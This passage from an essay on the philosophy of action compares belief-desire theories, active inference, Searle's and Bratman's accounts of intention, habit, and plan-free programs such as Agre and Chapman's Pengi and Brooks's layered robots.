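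This explanation fits a man who has stopped doing nearly everything better than it fits Spence and Lippitt's rats, because hunger and thirst changed which way the rats went, and a general supply of energy could not do that. Depression therefore shows that a sincere judgement is not always enough for action, but it does not show that a separate desire is what is missing. On either explanation, the father's beliefs about the play would not be enough to predict whether he gets up.

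### Predictions in place of desires

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a more radical way of doing without desires. In his theory of active inference, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. When the signals differ from the prediction, the brain can revise the prediction or move the body to make it come true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, apply this theory to a hungry rat at a lever. In their account, the rat predicts that its hunger will end, so it also predicts that it will press the lever, and the second prediction makes it press.

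Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tested the idea on the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine must back up one slope to gather enough speed for the other. Their simulated agent solved it without any term for reward, value or utility. However, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) note in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that the researchers first showed the agent the correct sequence while it could not intervene. Once it could act, it made its observations match that sequence. By choosing what to show the agent, the researchers largely set its goal, as they could otherwise have done with a reward.

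A well-known objection is that an agent that only wanted to avoid prediction errors would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* replies that what is surprising depends on the agent's own model. Under most animals' models, sitting in the dark without food or water would be very surprising, so they leave.

Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) argues that the problem is still serious. As Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld put his challenge in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024), a starving person could get rid of the error by ceasing to predict that he eats when hungry. Defenders answer that the brain gives such predictions very high "precision", meaning that it treats them as so reliable that contrary evidence does not shift them. But some of these predictions need to shift. Junker and colleagues report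 a later argument of Klein's about a woman who drinks water when thirsty and learns that the water is contaminated. Her prediction has to resist the evidence of her thirst, or she would never drink, yet it has to give way to the news about the water. A Humean can explain her response by changing only how much she wants the water, leaving her other beliefs alone.

Yon and colleagues object that a single state cannot be both belief-like and desire-like. Someone reaching for a mug has to track where her hand is and also represent where she wants it. If the prediction "my hand is on the mug" has enough precision to drive the movement, the evidence that her hand is still by her side must count for little. Yet people correct a reach when something disturbs it mid-movement. Yon and colleagues also mention drug users who expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. They conclude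 that science should distinguish belief-like states from desire-like ones.

The charge that active inference merely renames desires best fits a newer version of the theory, from 2015, in which the agent scores each possible course of action partly by how close it expects the action to bring it to its "preferred outcomes". The model stores these outcomes in one table and what the agent has learned about its surroundings in others. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They argue that this preference is a desire, even though Friston calls it a prior belief, because it guides choice and persists after the agent learns that the world doesn't match it.

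The mathematics supports them. The part of the score that concerns preferences is called risk. If Q(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome that the agent expects from a course of action, and C(*o*) is the probability that its preferences assign to that outcome, then

risk = Σ Q(*o* | *a*) × ln [Q(*o* | *a*) / C(*o*)]

The agent keeps risk low partly by keeping Σ Q(*o* | *a*) × ln C(*o*) high. This is the expected-utility sum with ln C in place of U. If C is 0.9 for food and 0.1 for an empty arm, the corresponding utilities are about −0.1 and −2.3. Friston and colleagues show in *What is value* how prior beliefs can replace cost functions, but the translation also works in reverse. *Decision, Inference, and Information* derives a case in which active inference and a standard form of reward learning recommend the same policy, so an observer could not tell from such an agent's behaviour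 which theory was right.

Andy Clark maintains in *Beyond desire?* that desires are just webs of prior beliefs. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary and analyses desire as an inference that starts from the agent's feelings. Kiverstein and colleagues also think that feelings help to determine which predictions get high precision. This may well be how brains work, but if feelings settle which predictions the body will make true, they play the role that Humeans assign to desires.

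The two theories do differ about an agent that prefers no outcome to any other. All its options tie in the expected-utility formula, but under active inference it still chooses the one that will reduce its uncertainty most, so it explores, much like an unfed rat wandering through a maze. A Humean would probably say the agent wants information, but an AI system trained only to predict need not have even that desire.

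### What follows for plans

If the Humean theory is right, an agent needs no plan beyond its desires and its beliefs about means. What we call its plan may just be a chain of those beliefs. In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle describes a man who needs a coat. The man works out what he must have before he can have the coat, then what he must have before that, and begins by getting the last thing in the chain. Shakey's planning program also worked backwards from its goal.

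The theory does not settle whether the agent must have the whole chain of steps in mind before it starts. Tolman and Honzik's maze allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible series of turns. A rat could in principle work out the expected utility of every series and run the best one, following an explicit plan. If it chose at each junction instead, it would need no such plan, but it would need some value for each position in the maze as well as for the food. Nagel and McDowell leave the question open too, since they disagree with Humeans about what moves an agent, not about how it orders its steps.

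The two versions of active inference differ on whether action requires an explicit plan. In the older version, a firm enough prediction produces movement directly, without the agent comparing possible courses of action. In the newer one, the agent scores whole courses of action before it acts, which comes close to requiring an explicit plan.

A choice between two equally good options, like a donkey's choice between two bales of hay, is a harder case for all these views. Junker and colleagues note that some philosophers think the agent must then form an intention, because its beliefs and desires favour neither option. A tie-breaking rule could get the donkey to one of the bales. But someone who picks one of two equally attractive holidays goes on to book trains for it and turn down other invitations, and the beliefs and desires that left her undecided do not explain why she sticks to her choice.

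## The view that action needs an intention

Beliefs and desires can fail to produce action even when they clearly favour one option. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed as a law that a person will act if she wants something, thinks a certain act is the best way to get it, has no stronger desire against it, and is able to do it. Davidson replied in *Freedom to Act* that all of these conditions can hold and still "fail to ignite an action", because the person may never put her belief and her desire together. People don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and he saw no more reason to expect them to act on every reason they have. So Guthrie's complaint about Tolman's rat also applies to someone who has both a belief and a desire.

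Some philosophers responded that an agent also needs an intention, and that an intention is more than a belief plus a desire. One of their main arguments uses a case in which a belief and a desire cause the right movement, but the person has not acted.

### Davidson's climber

In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of his companion and knows that letting go of the rope would free him of the weight and the danger. The wish unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire would have been his reasons if he had let go on purpose, but his hands opened involuntarily, without his choosing to let go.

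One could try to exclude this case by requiring that the belief and desire first make the climber want to loosen his grip, and that this want then loosen it. Davidson thought this would not help, because the new want could also unnerve the climber, so one would still have to explain how it caused the movement. He concluded that beliefs and desires must cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way was.

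Davidson contrasted the climber with a gunman whose shot misses his victim by a mile but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman did not kill the man intentionally, and a natural explanation is that the death did not follow his plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls explaining such cases this way promising. The approach is less useful for the climber, because he did not carry out any plan.

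Two other replies in the encyclopedia better explain the case of the man who lets go of the rope. The first is that people adjust their intentional movements to circumstances. If the rope were sticky, a man letting go on purpose would open his hands wider, but a man who had lost his nerve would not. The second comes from Harry Frankfurt, who argued that an agent guides an action while it is happening, so it is a mistake to look only at what came before the movement. Searle's theory also relies on guidance, which it attributes to a special kind of intention.

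### Searle's two kinds of intention

Searle presented the theory in *Intention and action*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Intentionality*. He begins with "conditions of satisfaction", his term for what must happen or be true for a mental state to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and a desire succeeds if the desired thing happens. An intention succeeds only if the person performs the intended action. If a man intends to mow the lawn and a neighbour mows it first, the man gets the short grass he wanted, but he has not carried out his intention.

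Searle adds that the intention must itself bring about the thing intended. He calls this causal self-reference, because the content of the intention includes a reference to that very intention. For someone raising an arm, the contents are roughly as follows:

| Kind of intention | Content |
|---|---|
| Prior intention | "I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise it." |
| Intention in action | "My arm goes up as a result of this intention in action." |

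A prior intention is about a whole action, while an intention in action is about a movement. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario course notes on Searle's later work, explains that he takes an action to consist of an intention in action and the bodily movement it causes. With this definition, the content in the first row of the table becomes "this prior intention causes an intention in action, which causes my arm to go up". The notes add that the nearest ordinary word for an intention in action is "trying".

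Searle (1986), in *Minds Brains and Science*, argued that the two components of an action, the intention in action and the bodily movement, can occur separately. Wilder Penfield, a brain surgeon, made patients' limbs move without any intention of theirs by electrically stimulating part of the motor cortex. The patients were surprised and said things like "I didn't do that – you did it." William James described a patient who had an intention in action without the movement. The patient was told to raise his anaesthetised arm while someone held it down. He could not see the arm, and was surprised to learn later that it had not moved.

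This theory allows for actions that nobody decides on beforehand. Searle imagines sitting in a chair, thinking about a philosophical problem, and suddenly getting up and pacing about the room. He formed no prior intention to pace, but the pacing is still something he does, and according to Searle an intention in action causes it. Conversation is similar, since people seldom decide what to say before they say it.

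The climber's loosening grip, by contrast, is not an action, because his hands open without an intention in action, as Pacherie (2000) explains in *The content of intentions*. The same would be true if he had already decided to let go and the decision had unnerved him.

However, the same problem can arise between the intention in action and the movement. Pacherie adapts an example of Searle's in which a man wears electrodes that detect when he forms an intention in action to raise his arm. The electrodes switch on a magnet in the ceiling, which pulls up his metal watch and his arm with it. His intention in action causes his arm to go up, as the table requires, yet both philosophers are reluctant to say that he has carried out the intention. So an intention in action must also cause the movement in the right way, and Searle's formula does not specify what that way is.

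### Habit and the Background

For Searle, a habitual act, such as locking the front door on the way out, needs no prior intention, but it does need an intention in action. Without one, it would be something that happened to the person, like a hiccup. The standing tendency to lock the door is not an intention of either kind. Searle puts it, along with skills and abilities, in what he calls the Background, a set of capacities that intentions depend on but that are not mental representations.

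Searle's example is an intention to drive from London to Oxford. To form it, a person needs certain beliefs, such as that Oxford is within driving distance, but also the ability to drive. Searle thinks that no collection of beliefs and desires amounts to that ability. Someone could know every sentence in a driving manual and want to be in Oxford, yet still be unable to drive.

In *Social Rules and the Social Background*, Schmitz (2013) discusses Searle's example of an experienced baseball player who hits the ball and runs to first base. Searle denies that the player runs because he wants to follow the rules. In Searle's view, he runs out of habit, and the rules explain why he acquired that habit. The player can still intend to reach first base without consulting a stored rule that tells him to, so it does not follow that Searle thinks he runs without any intention.

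Miller and his co-authors treated a habit as a Plan that had become automatic, but for Searle a habit need not contain a plan at all. The Background can also end the regress in which using each plan requires another plan, because it consists of capacities, which do not have to be looked up and applied. Schmitz notes that Searle denies using a regress argument for the Background, although the Background plays the role that such arguments require.

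Schmitz also finds a dilemma in the idea. If Background capacities appear only in neural activity, it is rather mysterious what they contribute to behaviour. If they appear in intentional behaviour, as Searle says elsewhere, it is hard to see how a habit of treating people in a certain way differs from an intention to treat them that way. Schmitz proposes that habits and skills appear in mental events whose content does not involve concepts. A simpler difference between a habit and an intention is that people can usually drop an intention by changing their minds, but someone who decides to stop biting her nails may go on biting them for years.

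Searle does not require a plan made in advance. According to Proust's *Action* (2012), he holds that acts without a prior intention are still intentional and share part of the structure of planned ones. Some critics go further and deny that habitual acts involve any intention. On Searle's theory, if a driver sets out for the supermarket and absent-mindedly turns towards the office, she must have an intention in action for that turn, even though the turn conflicts with her prior intention.

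### From the decision to the movement

Anyone who distinguishes two kinds of intention has to explain how they are connected. Pacherie points out that they have very different contents. A prior intention to raise an arm describes a type of action, which the person could perform slowly or quickly, leading with the hand or with the upper arm. The intention in action has to be about one particular way of raising it. In her view, adding detail to the prior intention would not remove the difference, because only the prior intention uses concepts.

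Pacherie draws on the work of the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod to explain what an intention in action contains. Jeannerod argued that the brain prepares a movement by representing the goal and by representing the body as something that exerts force. When someone reaches for a glass of water, this representation includes estimates of the path of the arm, the shape of the hand and the force needed to lift the glass. The brain uses sight and touch to correct these estimates during the reach. The content of the intention in action therefore cannot be complete before the movement starts, because some of the necessary information becomes available only through moving.

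Jeannerod distinguished this way of representing an object from the way people represent it when they recognise it. His evidence included a patient with brain damage, studied by Melvyn Goodale and colleagues, who could not recognise objects but shaped her hand accurately to pick them up. Damage to a different brain pathway disrupts reaching and grasping but leaves people able to recognise objects. This supports Pacherie's claim that what guides a movement is different from a description of it. It also gives her an answer to the magnet case. If the man's intention in action represents the process by which he normally lifts his arm, a magnet pulling on his watch does not satisfy it.

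This still leaves the question of how people come to form prior intentions. Pacherie thinks this capacity comes from motor imagery, such as imagining catching a ball. Imagining a movement activates some of the same brain areas as making it, and both imagining and preparing a movement raise the heart rate. Jeannerod suggested that people become conscious of a motor representation when something blocks or delays the movement, because the representation then lasts long enough to reach awareness. According to Pacherie, this awareness could give people a sense of themselves as agents, which they need before they can decide to do something later. This is a plausible account of how the capacity for prior intentions arises, but it doesn't explain how a decision on Monday to phone the dentist leads someone to make the call on Friday.

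McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, avoids the problem of connecting two states by arguing that there is only one. A woman waiting on the kerb has decided to cross once the light is green. In Searle's theory, when she sees the light change, her prior intention begins to produce separate intentions in action directed at her leg movements. McDowell thinks that her original intention to cross the street becomes an intention in action while remaining an intention to cross the street. The change needs only her ability to keep track of time, provided that she hasn't forgotten or changed her mind and nothing prevents her from going.

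He supports this with an objection to Searle from Brian O'Shaughnessy. Halfway across, the woman still intends to walk the rest of the way, which is an intention about the future. Searle accepted this and replied that a shrinking remainder of the prior intention survives and keeps producing new intentions in action until she reaches the other side. McDowell finds this needlessly complicated. If one intention lasts throughout, the part of the crossing still ahead of her naturally shrinks as she walks. She only needs to keep track of how far she has got.

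McDowell's account is simpler and fits the way people talk about crossing streets, but it does less to explain how they start crossing. Suppose the light turns green and the woman sees it, remembers her intention, has not changed her mind, and still stands there. McDowell would have to say either that something prevented her or that her intention had lapsed. He writes that for the intention to become an intention in action is just for her to start doing what she intended. That may be true, but if it is, the change in her intention can't explain why she starts.

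### Animals and causal self-reference

The mental content Searle describes seems rather elaborate for a cat pouncing on a mouse. David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and McDowell objected that he makes the content of acting and seeing too sophisticated by including causal self-reference in it. They agreed that an intention succeeds only if it causes the movement, but denied that the intention has to represent this requirement.

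Searle replied that his critics had confused what an intention represents with how it represents it. The sentences in the table are a theorist's description, and an agent can satisfy them without having the concept of causation or thinking about its own intentions. Similarly, a child who lacks the concept of velocity can still throw a ball to where her brother is about to be.

Pacherie accepts the distinction but thinks the reply would be more convincing if Searle could show how an intention refers to itself without such thoughts. She suggests a way to do this, using the example of someone who is about to drink from a glass at 10:00 when a loud noise startles her and she forgets about it. At 10:05 she forms a new intention to drink from the same glass and does so, making exactly the movement she had been about to make. In drinking, she carries out only the later intention. Pacherie explains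 this without supposing that either intention contains a thought about itself. The earlier intention was based on seeing the glass at 10:00, and seeing it then played no part in the process that led her to drink. Perception, which many animals also have, can therefore tie an intention to one occasion.

Pacherie also argues that an agent can have an intention in action without having concepts, since otherwise young children and animals presumably could not act. She thinks that to form prior intentions, however, an organism must have concepts of actions and some conscious grasp of its own intentions in action. If she is right, a hungry rat in Spence and Lippitt's maze could have an intention in action as it turned left, even if it could not decide beforehand to go left. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because hunger would have sent the rats left whether or not an intention came between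 the hunger and the turn.

### The gaps between reasons and action

Searle later put more weight on the fact that a decision does not guarantee an action. In *Rationality in Action*, Searle (2001) describes what he calls gaps between a person's reasons and actions. A union member may have good reasons to vote for a strike but not yet have decided to. Once she has decided, she may still fail to raise her hand. She may also start a long task, such as writing a book, and then give up. Searle claims that people do not normally experience any of these stages as enough to cause the next.

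He argues that when beliefs and desires directly cause an act, the act is usually irrational, as when someone acts from addiction. In most rational action, the person has to decide which desires to act on. This is almost the opposite of Davidson's account of acting for a reason.

Searle's gaps differ from the gap between knowledge and action because they concern how a person experiences deciding and acting. Times Higher Education's *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?* points out, as Searle admits, that experiencing a gap does not guarantee that one exists in the underlying brain processes. A voter could feel that nothing had yet determined whether she would raise her hand, even though processes in her brain had already determined it.

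Tuomela (2002), reviewing the book in *Rationality in Action*, questions whether the gaps matter when someone does act. If a woman opens a window to air a room, Tuomela argues, her beliefs, desires and intention were together enough to cause the action on that occasion, although the same kinds of states might not be enough on another. This seems right, and it resembles Dancy's point that striking a match causes the flame even though some matches fail to light. But it doesn't explain why she sometimes opens the window and sometimes intends to but stays in her chair. Searle answers that the agent makes a reason effective by choosing to act on it, though this leaves open how the agent does so, a question Guthrie could have raised.

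Tuomela also objects that Searle is attacking a straw man, since most theorists already include intentions alongside beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simpler view, which leaves out intentions, has become much less popular, though the entry cites a recent defence by Neil Sinhababu. Theorists who include intentions often do so because of Michael Bratman, whose theory gives decisions a specific function.

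### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a kind of commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argued that intentions can control conduct and settle what to do in a way that desires do not.

Bratman's theory explains the behaviour of the woman who cannot choose between two equally attractive holidays. Suppose she picks a holiday at the lakes over one on the coast. Her intention settles the question, so she stops comparing the two and reconsiders only if something relevant changes. It also gives her new problems to solve, such as how to get there and where to stay. If she never solves them, she will not be able to go, and Bratman would say that her plans are incoherent.

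The intention also filters her options. If a friend invites her to a party in the city that weekend, she can turn it down without calculating how much she would enjoy it, because she cannot be in both places. She reconsiders only if the party is important enough. The expected-utility formula has no such filter, since it compares every available act.

Once the woman has bought a train ticket to the lakes, a belief-desire pair can explain why she goes there, because the coast would now cost her a second fare. But the fare doesn't explain why she buys a ticket to the lakes an hour after choosing them, when the two holidays are still equally attractive. A defender of the belief-desire view could add that she also wants to stop dithering. That might be enough, although a desire to stand by her earlier choice gives that choice much the same role as an intention.

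Bratman thought people need intentions like this because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. For the same reasons, most of their plans are partial. The woman can intend to go to the lakes in June without having decided which train to take, and it would often be foolish to decide that so early.

He also distinguished having a plan for roasting lamb, in the sense of knowing a recipe, from planning to roast some. This distinction shows that a merely learned Plan, in the theory of Miller and his co-authors, lacks commitment, but it does not describe the mechanism that produces commitment.

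In 1988 Bratman and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, described how one might build such a mechanism. They designed an artificial agent that stores its current plans explicitly and checks each new option against them. The agent discards any option incompatible with those plans, unless the option meets a preset condition for reconsidering them. Such a program might not really intend anything, but the design shows that commitment need not be mysterious. Programmers still have to supply the part that carries out the plans.

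Bratman regarded people as planning agents but allowed that other creatures could act purposefully without being planners. He also thought that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that.

His argument for this uses a pair of video games. An ambidextrous player plays both at the same time, one with each hand, and in each she tries to guide a missile to a target. The games are linked so that hitting either target ends both games, and if she is about to hit both at once, they shut down and she hits neither. She knows this, but each target is hard to hit, so she sensibly tries for both. She hits the left one through her own skill.

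Bratman concludes that she intended to hit neither target in particular, although she must have intended something, such as to hit one of the two. She did hit the left target intentionally, since she was trying to hit it and succeeded in just the way she was trying to. But if that meant she intended to hit it, she must also have intended to hit the right target, because she was trying equally hard to hit that one. She knew she could not hit both, and Bratman thinks it is irrational to have intentions that one believes one cannot carry out together, yet there was nothing irrational about her strategy.

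Hugh McCann objected that saying the player was only trying to hit each target does not remove the conflict, because she still has two goals she knows she can't both achieve. He argued that if it is reasonable for her to have those goals, it might be equally reasonable to have the corresponding intentions. Bratman's defence is that intentions have a special role in planning. Someone who intends to hit the left target can plan on having hit it, for example by arranging what to do next, whereas someone merely trying to hit it cannot.

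Searle can accept much of this, because an intention in action is close to what people ordinarily call trying. The player can have one such intention for each hand, even though only one can succeed. Bratman's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who infers a plan from behaviour. An observer who saw the player hit the left target on purpose might conclude that she had planned to hit it, but on Bratman's view the observer would be wrong.

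## The view that no explicit plan is needed

Bratman's player can hit a target on purpose without having planned to hit it. Some philosophers and robot builders go further and say that much purposeful behaviour involves no explicit plan at all. One of their main arguments comes from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle opposed the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. Suppose a driver brakes before an icy bend. On the view Ryle attacked, her braking is intelligent because she first thought of the rule that one should brake before a bend. But people can also think of rules well or badly. She had to pick that rule rather than one about parking, and she had to see that it applied. If every intelligent act gets its intelligence from an earlier one, then her choice of rule needed an earlier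 act of considering how to choose rules, and that act needed another. The series would never end, so she could never brake.

So at least some intelligent acts do not follow from another intelligent act of thinking, though they might still follow from a plan. In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle that people can apply what they know without first considering it. Ryle's regress counts against the idea that conscious thought comes before every intelligent act, but a brain could hold explicit plans and consult them automatically, as a car's navigation system does.

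Ryle thought that intelligent behaviour shows skill, which he contrasted with mindless habit. In *Introduction*, their survey of work on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) explain that he regarded a habit as a disposition to repeat the same behaviour. They think this is inaccurate, because someone who picks up a coffee cup entirely out of habit still adjusts the reach and grip to the cup's position.

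### Acting out of habit

If habits are that flexible, they may be the most common kind of purposeful behaviour that needs no explicit plan. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, defines a habitual action as one that a person has repeated, now does automatically (without deliberating or trying), and still controls. Control distinguishes a habit from a reflex. Nobody can stop their leg from kicking when a doctor taps their knee in the right place, but a British driver who comes off the ferry at Calais can stop himself from driving on the left, and we would blame him if he didn't.

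On Pollard's view, behaviour can be both automatic and under control. Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, reports that Pollard requires only "intervention control", so the driver need not be directing his habit all the time as long as he can step in. Douskos himself doubts that habits always exclude deliberation.

Philosophers who think that every action comes from an intention can reply to Pollard that habits produce intentions, which then produce behaviour. Randolph Clarke gives the example of Sam, who shaves every workday and has a standing policy of doing so. When Sam finishes breakfast, he automatically acquires an intention to go and shave. On this account, that intention contains a plan for shaving and leads him to shave.

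Douskos (2017), in *Habit and Intention*, objects that this cannot explain slips. In the earlier example, a driver sets out to visit a friend but absent-mindedly takes the road to her office. If her habit had given her an intention to drive to the office, she would be driving there intentionally, and she plainly isn't. The same habit takes her to the office on weekdays, so Douskos concludes that it does not operate by producing intentions on those days either.

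Douskos gives a good argument that the driver did not intend to drive to the office. The argument that she had no intention of any kind is weaker, because Douskos accepts that she turned left intentionally. Searle could say that an intention in action guided the turn, but this would not explain why she turned left there, when her friend lives straight ahead. Her habit explains that, and Douskos seems right that no intention does.

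In *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, Kalis and Ometto (2019) argue that habitual behaviour can be action even when no intention starts it. They follow Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1957 that people act intentionally when they know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. A woman who runs at nine every morning may reach for her shoes without a thought, but if someone asks why, she can say that she is going running. Similarly, a cook can say that he is grabbing an onion to chop it, chopping it to make risotto, and making risotto for Christmas dinner.

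Habits can still defeat the purposes they usually serve. Kalis and Ometto retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. In a similar case, a runner with an injured knee reaches for her shoes as usual and is then surprised. Kalis and Ometto say that she knew all along that she was reaching for her shoes, and that she is surprised by the injury, which she had forgotten.

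The cook's answers amount to a plan for making risotto, but on this view he need not have gone through it before he started. His knowledge of how the steps fit together is part of what he is doing. Whether someone can give such answers is a plausible test of whether a habit counts as action. The test explains less about what causes the cook's movements, because Kalis and Ometto deny that a special mental cause makes behaviour intentional. It is also hard to apply to a rat, which cannot answer questions.

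### Dreyfus and Searle on skill

Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people often act without representing a goal, an idea he took largely from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone looking at a large painting steps back until it looks right, without a particular distance in mind. Dreyfus thought that an expert tennis player moves in much the same way. She feels a tension when her position is slightly wrong, and her body moves to reduce it, although she could not have said beforehand what the right position was.

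Merleau-Ponty's evidence included a German soldier named Schneider who suffered brain injuries in the First World War. As Bermúdez and Felletti describe him, Schneider could still perform habitual actions but had great difficulty with arbitrary movements, such as pointing to his nose as opposed to grabbing it. Merleau-Ponty inferred that routine bodily action does not depend on the kind of thought that deliberate movement requires.

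Searle replied that Dreyfus had confused what acting feels like with what makes an action succeed. The tennis player may have nothing in mind except the ball, but she is trying to win the point, and if she hits the ball into the net she has failed. For Searle, her trying represents that goal because it has conditions of satisfaction, even if she has no picture or sentence in her mind. He added that practice changes what people intend. A beginner on skis intends to put her weight on the downhill ski, whereas a racer intends to win the race, and her trained body controls the skis.

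Part of this dispute is about the word "representation". Dreyfus could accept that the player's shot succeeds or fails, and Searle did not claim that her brain stores a description of the shot. But they disagree about whether skilled movement depends on a goal, and Searle's position is stronger. Bermúdez and Felletti note that people sign their names more slowly when the signature matters, and can use their driving habits to reach a restaurant they have never visited. The goal must affect the skill somehow, which is difficult to explain if skilled movement involves nothing like a representation. This does not require a plan for the individual movements, and Searle did not think there was one.

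### A program without a plan

Engineers can check what they have put in a machine more easily than anyone can check what a tennis player's brain contains. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program of the same name that engages in "apparently planful activity" without an explicit model of its world. The program plays a video game called Pengo, in which the player moves a penguin around a board of ice cubes. Bees can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking a cube at it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube at it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something.

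In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) explains that Pengi keeps track of things like "the bee I am attacking", whichever bee that is at the moment. He calls this deictic representation. It identifies things by their relation to the player and what the player is doing, so the same circuitry works for every bee. A conventional program would name each bee (BEE-34, for example) and keep an up-to-date model of the board. Pengi's decisions come from a network of logic gates that has no memory of its own. A separate visual system can place a few markers on the screen and follow the things they mark.

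Agre calls one manoeuvre Pengi's best trick. Suppose the penguin wants to kill a bee but no cube is in line with it. There is a cube to the left, and further along the same row a second cube stands just past the point directly above the bee. If the penguin kicks the first cube to the right, it will stop against the second, right above the bee. The penguin can then kick it down. A planning program might work out all four moves in advance, but Pengi chooses each one separately:

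| What the visual system finds | What Pengi does | Why a planning program does the same |
|---|---|---|
| No cube is in line with the bee, but the first cube would stop above it if kicked right | moves to the left of the first cube | it is at step 1 |
| The penguin is beside the first cube, and the way is still clear | kicks the cube right | it is at step 2 |
| The first cube is now above the bee | moves to the top of the cube | it is at step 3 |
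| The penguin, cube and bee are in line | kicks the cube down | it is at step 4 |

By the last move, Pengi's action doesn't depend on whether the penguin put the cube there. Pengi can do something else if the bee flies off after the second move, and it can switch to a better target if one appears. Agre and Chapman (1988) point out in *What are plans for?* that a program following the four-step plan would have to keep checking a long list of things that might have spoiled the plan.

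Pengi does take the future into account. To find where a sliding cube will stop, its visual system traces the cube's path and puts a marker on the first thing in the way. Agre concedes that the line between this and simulating the future is not entirely clear, though Pengi has no general ability to simulate. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman also rejects the common description of Pengi as purely reactive, because its markers preserve information from one moment to the next, so the same input can lead to different actions.

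Agre argues that calling the network of gates a plan would use the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". The network would fit Miller and his co-authors' broad definition of a Plan, as an old furnace's relays do, but nothing in Pengi represents the four moves in order. Pengi therefore shows that a system can carry out an organised series of steps towards an outcome without an explicit plan.

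Pengi does not show that such a system can do without representations, because "the bee I am attacking" is a representation. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, contest the claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, and Pengi is poor evidence for such a strong claim. The program is also a modest player. Agre says it wins from time to time and is a little better at the game than he is. It does silly things in situations its builders did not wire it for.

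Chapman later built a simpler program, Blockhead, to answer the complaint that systems like Pengi could not handle tasks with huge numbers of possible situations. Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks, such as one that spells "fruitcake". With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, yet Blockhead's central circuit has only 152 gates. The program finds the next letter in the model stack, looks for a matching block, clears away anything on top of it and puts it in place. A marker tracks the program's place in the stack.

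The task takes many steps in a strict order. Blockhead has no internal list of these steps and doesn't need one, because the stack it is copying supplies the order. The example shows that a plan can be outside the system that uses it, but it doesn't show that the task needs no plan.

### Programs and advice

Agre and Chapman thought plans could be useful, but they distinguished using a plan as a program from using it as advice. A computer executes a program by performing each instruction as written, so the programmer has to provide for everything that might happen. A person who follows advice has to work out what it means in the situation at hand, and can ignore parts of it.

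They tested this with directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station three blocks away. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who did not know the area all got there, even though there was no sign for Essex Street near the crossing. They also had to make a short detour around a fence, which was not in the directions, and realise that a car park was not the "first right". A robot that could only execute the directions would probably have turned into the car park.

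The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who influenced both of them, argued that people's plans are generally like this. In her view, a plan is one resource among others that people use to decide what to do, and it does not determine the details of their actions. *Plans and Situated Actions* opens with Thomas Gladwin's comparison of European navigators with those of Truk in the Pacific. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. The Trukese navigator starts with an island to reach and steers by the wind, waves and stars. He can point towards the island at any time but cannot describe his course.

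The contrast is probably too sharp, since Pacific navigators also memorise the stars that lead from one island to another. But it shows the difference between having a goal and having a plan. The navigator in Gladwin's description represents his destination explicitly and works out how to get there as he goes.

If plans are advice, they cannot explain how knowledge leads to action, because an agent that interprets advice must already be able to act. Agre and Chapman accept this. They think people continually decide what to do now, with or without a plan, and that a separate theory has to explain how. Treating plans as advice also suggests a use for Miller and colleagues' Plans that requires no mechanism to execute them whole. For example, someone making risotto can glance at the recipe when she is unsure and otherwise go by what is in the pan.

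### Jigsaws and tea trays

Rodney Brooks, who worked at MIT alongside Agre and Chapman, designed mobile robots that were even simpler internally. He built them in layers. Each layer linked sensors to a simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, and some layers could override others. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) describes a robot that collects drink cans. When the scene stops moving past its camera and a streak of red appears, the layer that controls the hand takes over. The robot needs no description of a can, and it doesn't compare the possible outcomes of grasping and not grasping.

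Kirsh attributes to Brooks the view that perhaps 97% of human activity works without concepts. Kirsh agrees that a startling amount does, and gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. A player can try a piece, see whether it fits and move on. A piece that fits never spoils a later move, so the player has no reason to look ahead.

Making tea for guests is different because the host has to have enough water, cups and biscuits, and arrange the tray so that the last plate fits and nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. Once everything is laid out, simpler control can handle the pouring and stirring. Kirsh thinks other tasks also need more than perception, including predicting what other people will do, guarding against unseen dangers, and following a new recipe. He also doubts that simple control can manage many desires at once. A hungry person at the fridge may care about taste, diet and a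 good lunch later, and a fixed ranking of hunger over thirst would not settle what to eat.

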